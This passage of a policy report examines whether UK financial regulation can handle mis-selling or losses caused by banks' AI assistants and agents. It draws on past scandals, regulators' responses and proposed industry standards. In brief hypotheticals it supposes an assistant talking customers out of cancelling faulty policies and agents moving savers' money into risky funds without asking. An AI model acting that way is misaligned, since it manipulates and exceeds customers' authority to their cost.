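| Post Office Horizon | More than a decade | Over 13,300 people paid so far | £1.67 billion in redress so far |

#### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American trading firm. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, found that in 2005 Knight had moved a piece of code in its order-routing software, which broke a function the firm no longer meant to use. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the broken function, which kept trying to fill them after they were already filled. Over the next 45 minutes, the software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212.

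Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so automated systems can lose money fast enough for the two-week claim. But Knight was trading with its own money in a market where a bad order takes effect at once. A customer who buys the wrong insurance loses money gradually, through premiums that may run for ten years.

Before the market opened and the loss began, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Nobody acted on them, possibly because they were not designed as alerts. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. About 19,000 orders went out for each one that came in, so even a very crude check could have caught the problem.

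#### TSB

TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform in April 2018, and the platform failed immediately. All the bank's branches and a significant proportion of its customers had problems, and normal service did not return until December, according to the Bank of England. The fault affected millions of people at once, and they noticed right away because many of them couldn't use their accounts.

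Yet TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, or about £6 for each of its 5.2 million customers. It would take more than 1,100 payouts of that size to equal PPI. The two regulators' fines were larger, at £48.65 million in total. Losing access to an account can be very distressing, but most customers still had their money when service returned.

#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme comes closest to the pattern in the warning, although it involved a government and benefit claimants. It took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with the earnings they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The system would spread that income across the year as A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would seem to have been earning while on benefits. If they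 couldn't explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

Department staff used to check mismatches themselves. The new system left that work to the recipients, and the number of discrepancies identified rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, according to a minister's figures in Junkee's *Bludgers And Imaginary Debt*. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* reported that the scheme affected at least 200,000 people between November 2016 and March 2017.

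The department recovered money far more slowly than it sent letters. In the first six months of the 2016–17 financial year, it demanded A$300 million and recovered A$24 million, an average of A$23 million demanded and less than A$2 million recovered per fortnight. Recovery was slow partly because people were on repayment plans, some as low as A$5 a week.

By December 2016, the scheme already faced sustained public criticism and a spike in complaints, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017). But the government kept it going for almost three more years. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest settlement, Beach (2026) said the government did so despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against its method. By the end, it had unlawfully demanded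 A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people.

The government made refunds, the simplest part of the redress, fairly quickly. It had returned A$707.9 million by the time of the first settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Compensation for the wider harm took much longer. The first settlement added A$112 million and the second A$475 million, and people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. At about two Australian dollars to the pound, the refunds and compensation total less than £700 million, under 2% of the PPI redress.

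#### Horizon

Faults in Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, produced false shortfalls, and the Post Office made the people who ran the branches pay for them. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that between 2000 and the autumn of 2013 the Post Office also prosecuted postmasters and others who worked in its branches.

Horizon did its harm slowly because the Post Office kept defending it. Senior people knew that the version in use until 2010 could make errors, but Payne (2025) reported in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". A fast system could have ruined more lives without making many more errors, if the people in charge had treated every error as proof of theft.

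The Post Office Horizon scandal had few victims by the standards of PPI, but the cost per person is very high. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) puts redress at about £1,666 million for over 13,300 claimants, or about £125,000 each. At that average, redress for 306,000 people would match PPI. A bank's AI system could falsely flag that many customers as fraudsters in two weeks. But a false flag costs £125,000 only if people act on it as the Post Office did, by taking someone's savings and livelihood or having them convicted. That takes months or years, and someone could stop and check at many points along the way.

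### What slows losses down

UK buyers can usually cancel general insurance within 14 days, and income protection or PPI within 30. After a fortnight of faulty sales, every customer in the example could therefore still cancel. Few would know they had a reason to, so the right is most useful if the bank finds the fault and tells them. An assistant trained to keep customers might persuade some of them not to cancel. A borrower who has completed on a mortgage has no similar right.

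Sales volumes are a stronger limit, because people buy homes or review their pensions only occasionally. A persuasive assistant might sway more of those decisions, but it can't easily make many more people move house. An AI agent could weaken this limit if customers let it switch their savings, insurance or pensions whenever it found a better deal. It could switch a million customers in one night because it wouldn't need a sales conversation with each of them.

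Payment limits protect individual accounts better than they protect a whole bank. Many banks let customers transfer more than £3,830 a day online. An agent with access to 10 million accounts could take that amount from each and cause a loss on the scale of PPI without exceeding any customer's limit. Knight had a similar weakness. The SEC found that its financial controls could not stop orders that took the firm as a whole over its capital limits.

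Whether a bank can reverse the loss depends on where the money went. If an agent moves cash into the wrong account at the same bank, staff can move it back and pay the lost interest. If the agent sells a customer's shares and the price then rises, the bank has to buy them back at the higher price.

Investments are the most plausible way for customers to lose £38 billion within two weeks. Suppose agents at several firms, all running on the same model, move £20,000 for each of 10 million cautious savers into a risky fund, and the fund then falls by 19%. The savers would lose £38 billion, and refunding their charges would not make up the loss. If the market recovered before firms worked out the redress, they might owe much less.

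That would require agents to control £200 billion and invest it without asking the customers. UK finance is a long way from this, since very few firms use agents with broad autonomy. A firm that does give agents such powers could cap the total they may move in a day across all accounts. With a cap of £100 million, a 19% fall would cost the firm's customers at most £19 million for each day the agents kept investing.

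## Whether existing UK rules already cover AI

The Consumer Duty does not require banks to cap the money their AI agents can move in a day. But a bank whose agents put cautious savers into a risky fund would probably still have broken the Duty, because the FCA set the results firms must achieve and left the methods to them. The rules could therefore already forbid everything that might go wrong without specifying how firms should prevent it, and the warning's fifth premise is about prevention.

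### One bad recommendation

Suppose the bank's AI assistant recommends income protection to a self-employed decorator who is taking out a loan. The policy excludes the self-employed, so he pays premiums for cover he can never use. Nobody at the bank intended this, and an outside company supplies the language model behind the assistant.

The Consumer Duty requires the bank to act to deliver good outcomes for its retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and monitor the outcomes they get. The Duty makes no exception for recommendations from an AI system. Separate insurance rules require the bank to take reasonable care that its advice suits the customer.

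The bank only had to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact words that caused it. This weakens any argument that the fault was unforeseeable because nobody can test everything a generative system might tell customers. Any insurance seller knows that customers may buy policies with exclusions that apply to them, a mistake the PPI scandal made well known. A bank that launches a system knowing it can't fully test it also has more reason to watch the results. The bank's argument would be stronger for a very unusual failure, such as an assistant that gave bad advice only to people who wrote in Welsh.

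#### The senior manager

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), each senior manager at the bank has a written statement of responsibilities. To penalise one of them for the decorator's policy, a regulator would have to prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

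Whether a manager took reasonable steps is the hardest part to judge. The head of insurance might say the technology department approved the assistant, and the head of technology might say the supplier vouched for the model. The regime has no senior management role specifically for AI, so the judgment depends on how the bank has divided the work.

UK regulators can hold an individual to account for outsourced technology. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a supplier was ready for the bank's disastrous IT migration. The fine came five years after the migration and was small beside the £48.65 million that TSB itself paid in fines.

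#### Model risk

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 covers model risk, the danger of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, but only if they have the PRA's approval to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Insurers, branches of foreign banks, many smaller UK banks and most wealth managers fall outside it. The wealth manager whose compliance head gave the two-week warning is probably outside it too.

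The PRA expects banks covered by its model risk principles to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk, have independent staff validate them and limit the use of any that perform badly. Its definition of a model is broad enough to include a system that produces text. Several of the institutions Zango interviewed could not identify all their AI tools. A large bank in that position may already fall short of what the PRA expects.

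But the PRA wrote SS1/23 to keep banks sound. A model that costs the decorator £60 a month does not threaten the bank's survival, so the bank might rank it as low risk and validate it lightly. The ranking would be wrong if the same fault affected a million customers.

#### Automated decisions

Data protection law gives people safeguards when a firm makes a significant decision about them with no meaningful human involvement. The firm has to tell them about the decision, let them contest it and have a person reconsider it if they ask. An automated loan rejection clearly qualifies, but a recommendation that the decorator was free to ignore probably doesn't, because he decided to buy. The safeguards therefore help a rejected borrower much more than someone who accepted a bad product.

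#### Getting the money back

The decorator can't sue the bank for breaking the Consumer Duty, because the FCA decided against giving customers that right. He can complain to the bank, then take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service if he is unhappy with the reply or hears nothing for eight weeks. The Ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and the bank has to pay any award if the decorator accepts the decision. He doesn't have to show how the model went wrong, only that he got a policy he could not use.

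One customer's complaint does not help others with the same policy. But the FCA can order the bank to stop using the assistant at once and to review its past sales. If many firms have the same problem, the FCA can set up an industry-wide scheme, as it did for motor finance.

The supplier owes the decorator nothing under any of these rules. The bank could try to recover its losses from the supplier, but their contract may limit how much it can claim.

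| Rules | Who answers | To whom | Did they exist when lenders sold PPI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty | The bank | FCA | No, they began in July 2023. Lenders had a broader duty to treat customers fairly |
| Insurance advice rules | The bank | FCA and the customer | From January 2005 |
| SM&CR | A named senior manager | FCA or PRA | No, it began for banks in 2016 and replaced a weaker regime |
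| SS1/23 | Banks with approved capital models | PRA | No, it took effect in May 2024 |
| Automated decisions | The bank | Data protection regulator and the customer | An earlier version did, from 2000 |
| Ombudsman | The bank | The customer | From 2001 |
| Industry-wide redress schemes | All the firms involved | FCA | In their present form, only from 2010 |

Today's regime is clearly stronger than the one PPI lenders faced. But the rule on suitable advice, which fits the decorator's case best, applied to PPI from January 2005, and it didn't stop big banks from selling single-premium policies for another four years, while the sales were profitable and the fines were small.

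### Why the FCA won't write AI rules

In June 2026 the FCA repeated that it would not introduce new regulations for AI, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026). It would rely on the Consumer Duty, the SM&CR and its existing expectations about governance. Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025) reported that the FCA took the same view of AI mortgage advice in December 2025. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard found that the Bank of England and the PRA share the FCA's view that existing frameworks, including SS1/23 and the rules on outsourcing, can deal with AI.

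The FCA's main reason is the speed of change. When it published the Mills Review of AI in July, the FCA said that it needed "to keep pace with a rapidly changing environment" and that its "principles-based, outcomes focussed approach" had been critical to doing so. A duty to deliver good outcomes applies both to chatbots and to agents that buy products by themselves, while a rule about chatbots written in 2023 might have been of little use for regulating those agents.

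A general duty can also cover harms that nobody thought to list. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* gives two examples of what the Consumer Duty could push firms to do without a separate AI rule: tell customers when they use AI, and make sure it doesn't discriminate against vulnerable people.

The High Court's 2011 ruling on PPI complaints also helps the FCA. The banks argued that they could not be held to broad principles if they had followed the detailed sales rules, and they lost. A bank that mis-sold insurance through an AI system would therefore get little help from arguing that there was no specific rule on AI. Detailed AI rules might even have encouraged banks to try the old argument again.

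The FCA also wants firms to experiment. British banks were ahead of European rivals in trying out AI agents for customers, partly because of the FCA's approach, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). NatWest, for example, was testing agents that investigate complaints. In the European Union, the AI Act had left firms unsure how regulators would treat such agents. Starting early may bring customers better services, but it also exposes them to faults that have not yet been found elsewhere.

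The existing rules may also change. In its work on mortgages, the FCA said that changes to disclosure and advertising rules were worth exploring further to "support innovation and smoother digital journeys". Disclosure rules can be tedious and ineffective, and PPI buyers received plenty of small print. But if the FCA relaxes them, customers will depend more on the assistant's explanation of what a policy excludes, and on the bank's ability to notice when that explanation is wrong.

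### The Treasury Committee's complaint

The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025 and published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, on 20 January 2026. The committee concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were "not doing enough" to manage the risks. It accused them of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

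The committee started from the fact that about three-quarters of firms already used AI. It heard that lenders and insurers could make decisions that customers couldn't understand or challenge, that closely tailored products could shut out disadvantaged people, and that chatbots were giving unregulated financial advice. It also pointed to risks to the whole financial system from cyber attacks, dependence on a few American technology companies, and trading systems that might all sell at once.

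Most of this evidence concerned exposure to risk rather than money customers had already lost. It is a fair basis for asking regulators to prepare, and a committee that waited for victims could also be criticised. But it doesn't show how likely a scandal is or strengthen the two-week estimate.

The committee had stronger evidence that firms were unsure what to do. Senior managers must show they took reasonable steps to control risks, but it was unclear how they could do that for systems whose outputs even developers can't fully explain. The law firm HFW also noted a concern that confusion about the rules could hold back adoption. Such confusion could make cautious banks abandon useful tools without stopping careless banks from launching bad ones.

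The committee made three main recommendations:

1. By the end of 2026, the FCA should publish comprehensive and practical guidance on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers must do to avoid blame for harm.
2. The FCA and the Bank of England should run stress tests designed for AI, to prepare firms for market shocks that it might cause.
3. By the end of 2026, the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would let financial regulators oversee them.

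The committee can't impose any of this. The authorities only have to reply, which they did on 16 April, days before Zango published its study.

All three rejected the "wait and see" charge, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Treasury said that firms already had to manage technology risks, including those from AI, and that it expected to make its first designations within the year. The Bank said it wanted responsible adoption to thrive while it protected the financial system. It cited SS1/23, which it called technology-agnostic and planned to build on in 2026, and its simulations of how AI trading agents might copy one another. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) adds that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments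 and markets.

The FCA replied that it had talked extensively with firms about their use of AI and that its 2024 AI Update had already explained how the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR apply to AI. It also runs a "Supercharged Sandbox", where firms can use computing power and realistic data to experiment before they involve customers.

The authorities' reply that existing rules already apply to AI partly missed the point, because the committee had largely accepted this. It wanted the FCA to explain what following those rules would involve. The FCA went some way towards meeting this request by promising to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

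### The Mills Review

In January 2026 the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director, to carry out the review, which looked ahead to 2030 and beyond. It drew on 140 written submissions, meetings and panels, according to PwC's *FCA-commissioned review sets seven-point AI agenda for retail finance* (2026). Mills published the results on 6 July in *The Mills Review* (2026).

The Mills review broadly agreed with the FCA on the rules. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, it found the current framework sound but likely to come under strain as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. The Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules would stay the same, although A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) expected the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous systems.

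Mills was more critical of how the FCA supervises. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) highlighted the review's conclusion that supervision can't continue firm by firm, because firms share the same AI. The Consumer Duty has the same limitation, since each bank answers only for its own customers and doesn't have to check whether its competitors bought the same model.

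The review's seven recommendations to the FCA's board include:

- securing and adapting the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need the FCA's authorisation and those that don't;
- strengthening oversight across the whole system;
- developing a trusted framework for AI agents that take part in financial services;
- building a supervisory model that itself uses AI agents;
- creating a public-interest AI service to help people understand and manage money.

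Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has also put more weight on system-wide risk. But his speech on the subject did not change the FCA's earlier stance, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA speaks on regulation in the age of AI* (2026).

### What the committee has got so far

By early December 2026, the authorities had acted on all three of the committee's requests but had fully met none of them.

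| Request | Progress by early December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance by the end of 2026 | FCA published examples in October and expectations for agentic AI in November | On time, but lawyers dispute how practical it is |
| Stress tests for AI | Bank of England has planned an AI scenario for 2027 | Not yet |
| Designation of major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 | Treasury has designated nine companies | For cloud providers, yes; for specialist AI developers, no |

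#### Guidance

The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in October, well before the deadline, and updated them on 1 December. They draw partly on AI Live Testing, so other firms can learn from the few that volunteered. But David Rundle's complaint that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects is serious, because the committee had asked for exactly that. He also sees a gap in senior managers' accountability.

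In November the FCA reminded firms that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). It also warned firms to communicate transparently, O'Hanlon reported in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026). The reminder leaves open how much testing would be enough to protect a manager whose agent went wrong.

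#### Stress tests

The Bank of England will include a scenario about frontier AI, the most capable models, in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyber attacks and disruption. A separate exercise this December will test how the authorities coordinate if several such incidents happen at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also cited recent incidents that showed how hard AI agents are to control.

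The committee had also asked about market shocks, on which the Bank has decided less. Sources told Bloomberg that AI is one option for the Bank's next exercise covering the whole financial system, in an article carried by Claims Journal as *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Officials worry that trading agents might all react to a crisis in the same way.

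Neither exercise would do much to test the compliance head's warning. A disruption test measures how quickly a bank restores a failed service, but an assistant can mis-sell insurance while running normally. A more relevant test would be to plant a faulty recommendation in a copy of the bank's system and time how long staff take to notice it, stop it and list the customers affected.

AI Live Testing comes closer, because the FCA can watch how a system treats real customers. The systems tested have included some that help people make spending and saving decisions, according to PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI*. However, participation is voluntary, and firms with the weakest controls have the least reason to take part.

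#### Critical third parties

The Treasury designated the relevant Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle companies as its first four critical third parties from 13 July. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on those four for their infrastructure. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment technology and payments.

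Microsoft and Google also sell AI models, but the Treasury's list of critical third parties doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models many financial firms use. The Treasury may add more companies, though it expects the total to stay small. Oversight covers only specific services that the financial system depends on, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

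Even if the Treasury designated every AI developer, the regime would do little for the decorator, because it exists to stop one supplier's failure from spreading. Rathi described the danger as "a single failure" that "can reverberate across the financial system", quoted in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. A model that runs without interruption but recommends the wrong policy hasn't failed in that sense. Banks also remain responsible for checking their own suppliers, so designation doesn't make the developer pay for bad advice instead of the bank.

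### Advice from outside the boundary

If the decorator had asked a general chatbot about the same policy, he would have had far less protection. A business generally needs the FCA's authorisation to advise people on whether to buy a particular financial product, but not to give general information. A chatbot can move from information to advice within a single reply, for example by explaining what income protection is and then naming a policy to buy. The companies that run general chatbots don't operate as authorised financial advisers, so a user who loses money can't take them to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The user could try to sue, but would have to pay for the case and contend with terms of use that disclaim responsibility for the advice.

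The bank may still bear some responsibility if the chatbot sends the decorator to the bank's website and he buys the policy there. The bank has to find out what he needs, and it might owe him redress if it never asked about his work. If the chatbot instead persuades him to cancel a good policy, no bank has sold him anything, and he probably bears the loss.

AI agents will make such cases harder. Suppose the decorator tells a technology company's agent to find him cover, and it wrongly ticks "employed" on the bank's form. The bank asked the right question but got a false answer from software it didn't choose, on a form the decorator never saw. Mills's proposed framework for agents would need to settle who pays in a case like this.

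The government has said it will bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act, and the FCA welcomed the plan. But the Act mainly deals with illegal content and protecting children. Bad insurance advice is usually legal, and the Act doesn't give people who follow such advice a way to claim compensation.

According to A&O Shearman, the FCA is to review its perimeter (the range of activities it regulates) within three to six months of the Mills Review, which means by early January 2027. Its November statement on agentic AI already addresses technology providers and social media platforms, but the FCA has little power over them unless they carry out regulated activities. The Treasury and Parliament are responsible for changing the perimeter.

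Developers might respond to a wider boundary by making chatbots refuse all questions about money, which would hurt people who can't afford an adviser and now get useful answers from chatbots. If the boundary stays where it is, a bank that makes its own assistant careful and slow may lose customers to a chatbot that answers everything with confidence. The public-interest service that Mills recommended could give people a safer alternative, provided that they used it.

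### Missing rules or missing instructions

The FCA can already act if a bank's AI system sells thousands of people insurance they can't use. It can stop the sales, fine the bank and make it pay redress. The evidence therefore doesn't show a lack of rules for regulated firms.

It does show a lack of instructions. A manager responsible for the decorator's assistant might reasonably want to know:

- how many conversations the bank should test before launch, and how many of them should involve customers whom the policy excludes;
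- whether the bank must repeat the tests each time the supplier updates the model;
- what evidence from a supplier counts as more than an assurance;
- what rate of unsuitable sales should make the bank switch the assistant off.

The Consumer Duty and the SM&CR leave all of these to the firm's judgement. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that the industry body's members wanted targeted clarity on how both apply to specific uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. LawFuel reported that the FCA published its October examples to help firms apply the existing framework to AI, which suggests that firms did not already know how.

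Firms have a motive to ask for more detail, since having followed an instruction is a convenient defence, but not all of them want it. Some of TheCityUK's members favoured non-binding examples, while others said any clarification should respond to clearly defined problems backed by evidence. They have a point, because a fixed number of test conversations could easily become a target that banks meet without learning anything.

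The fifth premise is therefore right about regulated firms only if it means that they lack practical instructions, because mis-selling through AI would still break the rules. But the rules don't protect users of general chatbots, and guidance written for banks can't extend that protection to them.

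## The proposal for a shared industry standard

Zango wants the industry to write the missing guidance, with regulators' help and the government's endorsement. UK firms already use this kind of guidance on money laundering.

### How the money laundering guidance works

UK law requires banks to check who their customers are and to report suspicions of money laundering, but it leaves much of the detail open, such as how to confirm the identity of someone who opens an account on a phone. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), a private body, supplies that detail. Its members are 14 trade associations, none of which represents consumers. They include UK Finance, the Association of British Insurers and the Building Societies Association.

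To change its guidance, the group publishes a draft, considers comments, revises the text and sends it to the Treasury. In a notice collected in Comsure's *JMLSG Other helpful material* (2017), the group told firms that they could use the new text immediately, but that it would gain legal status only when a Treasury minister approved it.

Under the 2017 *Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* regulations, a court deciding whether someone committed an offence must also decide whether they followed any relevant guidance that the Treasury had approved. JMLSG says the FCA considers the same question before it disciplines a firm. But the guidance is not law, and the group warns that following it does not guarantee that a firm will avoid liability.

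The wording uses "must" for what the law or the FCA's rules require and "should" for one way of complying. A firm can comply in another way, but it needs to record its reasons and may have to defend them to the FCA.

### What an AI version might contain

The guidance for the assistant that sold the decorator a useless policy might begin with the Consumer Duty, under which the bank *must* avoid causing foreseeable harm. It might add that the bank *should* test the assistant on customers affected by each exclusion, before launch and after every update to the model. A bank with a better test could use that instead and write down why. If the assistant still mis-sold policies, the FCA could ask whether the bank had followed the guidance or had a good reason not to.

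The legal status of approved money laundering guidance would be harder to copy. The law requires courts to consider that guidance, but no UK statute gives industry guidance on AI in finance the same role. Parliament could pass one. If it did not, the FCA could still endorse the standard, as it has endorsed trade bodies' guidance in the past.

An AI standard could also have some influence on complaints without official approval, because the Financial Ombudsman Service takes account of codes of practice and good industry practice when it decides what is fair. The decorator could point out that his bank skipped a test the industry recommends. That would help customers, but it also gives trade associations a reason to keep their recommendations modest.

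### The American framework

Zango's contributors compared the UK unfavourably with the United States, where the Treasury announced the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework on 19 February 2026. The Treasury led the project, but the industry did much of the work. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, published the framework. According to Financial IT, 108 financial institutions took part. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector* credits a group of regulators and a group of firms with developing the framework.

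The Cyber Risk Institute's framework builds on an earlier one for all industries from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST sorts AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Cyber Risk Institute added "control objectives", which are specific things a firm should have in place. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) counts 230 of them, with 81 under "govern", 47 under "map", 59 under "measure" and 43 under "manage". They range from writing an acceptable use policy to monitoring suppliers' contracts, according to the law firm Taft.

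A firm starts by completing a questionnaire about how it uses AI. Its answers place it in one of four stages, and each stage adds objectives to those of the previous stage.

| Stage | Typical use of AI | Control objectives | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Little, and none in critical functions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | Low-risk, non-critical tasks | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | Some higher-risk uses | 193 | 67 |
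| Embedded | Across the firm, including autonomous decisions | 230 | 37 |

For every objective, a reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence that they work. That makes 1,150 example controls and 920 examples of evidence, which is more detail than UK firms get from the Consumer Duty.

The framework is not binding. The U.S. Treasury said in *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* that the project focused on "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements". Nevertheless, in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), ZwillGen calls the framework "soft law" and expects it to influence bank examinations, audits and supplier contracts. A British bank can also use the framework, but would need to replace the references to American law.

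### From a principle to an instruction

Compiling an inventory of AI systems is a good test of how practical the framework is, because several of the firms Zango interviewed could not identify all their AI tools.

The general principle comes from NIST, which asks organisations to have "mechanisms" to inventory their AI systems and to give that work resources that match their risks. A firm could claim to follow this while doing almost nothing. NIST's explanation, copied in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-1.6*, goes a little further and describes a database that may hold each system's documentation, incident response plans, and contact details for the people responsible.

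The financial framework divides this principle into six objectives. They run from finding tools that staff use without approval to analysing the risks of all the firm's AI together, according to FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026). Leung (2026), in *NIST AI RMF GOVERN Function*, turns them into a month's work. Her steps are an adviser's reading of the framework, and she sells templates for carrying them out, but they are specific enough for a compliance team to start on Monday:

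1. Ask every department which AI tools it uses, approved or not.
2. Search suppliers' contracts for services that include AI.
3. Compare the results with the existing list of models.
4. Rank each system by risk.
5. Give each one a named owner, starting with the riskiest.

The entry for the bank's sales assistant might look like this, using fields that Leung recommends.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
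| Purpose | Recommends income protection to people taking out loans |
| Source | Outside supplier's language model |
| Risk | High |
| Data used | Customers' messages, loan applications and policy documents |
| Output | A recommendation that no employee approves first |
| Owner | Head of insurance |
| Last independent check | March, two model updates ago |
| Known limitations | Does not always ask whether the customer is self-employed |

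Anyone who read the last two rows would want to test the assistant again and probably stop it selling until it asked the right question. But an inventory can only record limitations somebody has found. If nobody had tested the assistant on self-employed customers, the final box would be blank and the entry would look better.

The framework is also awkward to start. FTI Consulting notes that a firm needs a rough inventory to answer the questionnaire, but building the inventory is one of the tasks that follow from the questionnaire. Firms with the worst records will therefore find it hardest to begin.

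The framework is less helpful for deciding when to switch the assistant off. It calls for firms to set limits for each type of risk and use, according to Leung, but each firm chooses its own numbers. One bank could stop selling when 0.5% of policies were unsuitable while another tolerated 5%, and both could show an examiner a documented limit.

### Singapore and the EU

Zango's press release says that Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published "an equivalent" in March 2026, but gives neither the document's title nor its legal status. The authority has two relevant projects. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. Its guidelines are not law, but it considers how well a firm follows them when assessing that firm. In Project MindForge, it has worked with banks and insurers on practical advice. MindForge resembles Zango's proposal,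 while the guidelines are closer to what the Treasury Committee wanted from the FCA. The word "equivalent" leaves unclear whether the document is advice that firms helped to write or a set of expectations from the regulator.

The release also claims that the EU has no comparable standard. That is defensible only if a comparable standard means a detailed list of controls for finance. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it classes AI as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, or if it assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Providers and users of these systems have duties that include managing risk, keeping logs and arranging human oversight.

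Those duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The European Parliament and the member states both backed December 2027 as the new date for systems of this kind. The EU wrote the law first and then faced the same shortage of practical instructions that Zango's contributors complained about.

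The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion in August 2025 advising national supervisors on how insurers should govern AI that the Act does not class as high-risk. The opinion is relevant to an assistant that only recommends policies, because the Act does not list recommending policies as a high-risk use.

### What the UK has done since April

The UK government published the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* on 14 July 2026. Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, whom the government had appointed as "AI Champions" in January, wrote it. The plan's main aim was to get firms to adopt AI faster, but it identified the same problem as Zango. Firms liked the regulators' broad principles but found the guidance scattered, and they wanted to know how the principles applied to actual uses of AI.

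Rees and Dhawan called for "a clear, authoritative single source of cross-regulator guidance", but they formally recommended only that regulators consider how to make support more accessible, perhaps through a hub with an information portal and access to experts. A portal would save compliance officers some searching, but they still would not know how many conversations to test if no regulator had published an answer.

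Two other recommendations would add something new:

- **Sharing incidents and near misses.** Firms would report AI failures, and failures they had narrowly avoided, to a common repository that did not name them. If one bank found that its assistant was quoting an out-of-date travel policy, others could check theirs the same day.
- **Assessing suppliers.** An independent assessor would check AI suppliers against agreed standards for qualities such as reliability and security. Firms could rely on the resulting certificate for basic checks but would remain responsible for how they used the model.

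Both would be voluntary and led by industry. The authors gave them medium priority and suggested that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, where firms and the authorities already work together on disruption, might support them.

According to Stevens & Bolton's *AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the government accepted every recommendation and said it would work with regulators and industry on next steps. This committed it to fairly little, since many of the recommendations are to consider or explore an idea. Neither the plan nor the government's acceptance created an AI counterpart to the JMLSG.

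Before the proposal, in June 2025, the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), whose members include large banks, released the first version of an AI governance framework. Columbro (2025), in *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*, celebrated its completion in less than a year. Anyone can use the framework, but it lacks the ministerial approval that gives money laundering guidance its weight in court. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries, has also consulted on a set of "sound practices" for AI. Zango was right that the UK had no officially endorsed standard, but a group writing one could build on this existing work.

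### What a shared standard could improve

Firms duplicate a lot of each other's work. If 50 banks use the same three language models and each assesses all three for security and reliability, they carry out 150 assessments. A shared scheme could reduce that to three. Each bank would still have to test the models with its own products and customers, but it could use the time saved to do so. Small firms would gain most, because they are least able to pay for specialists.

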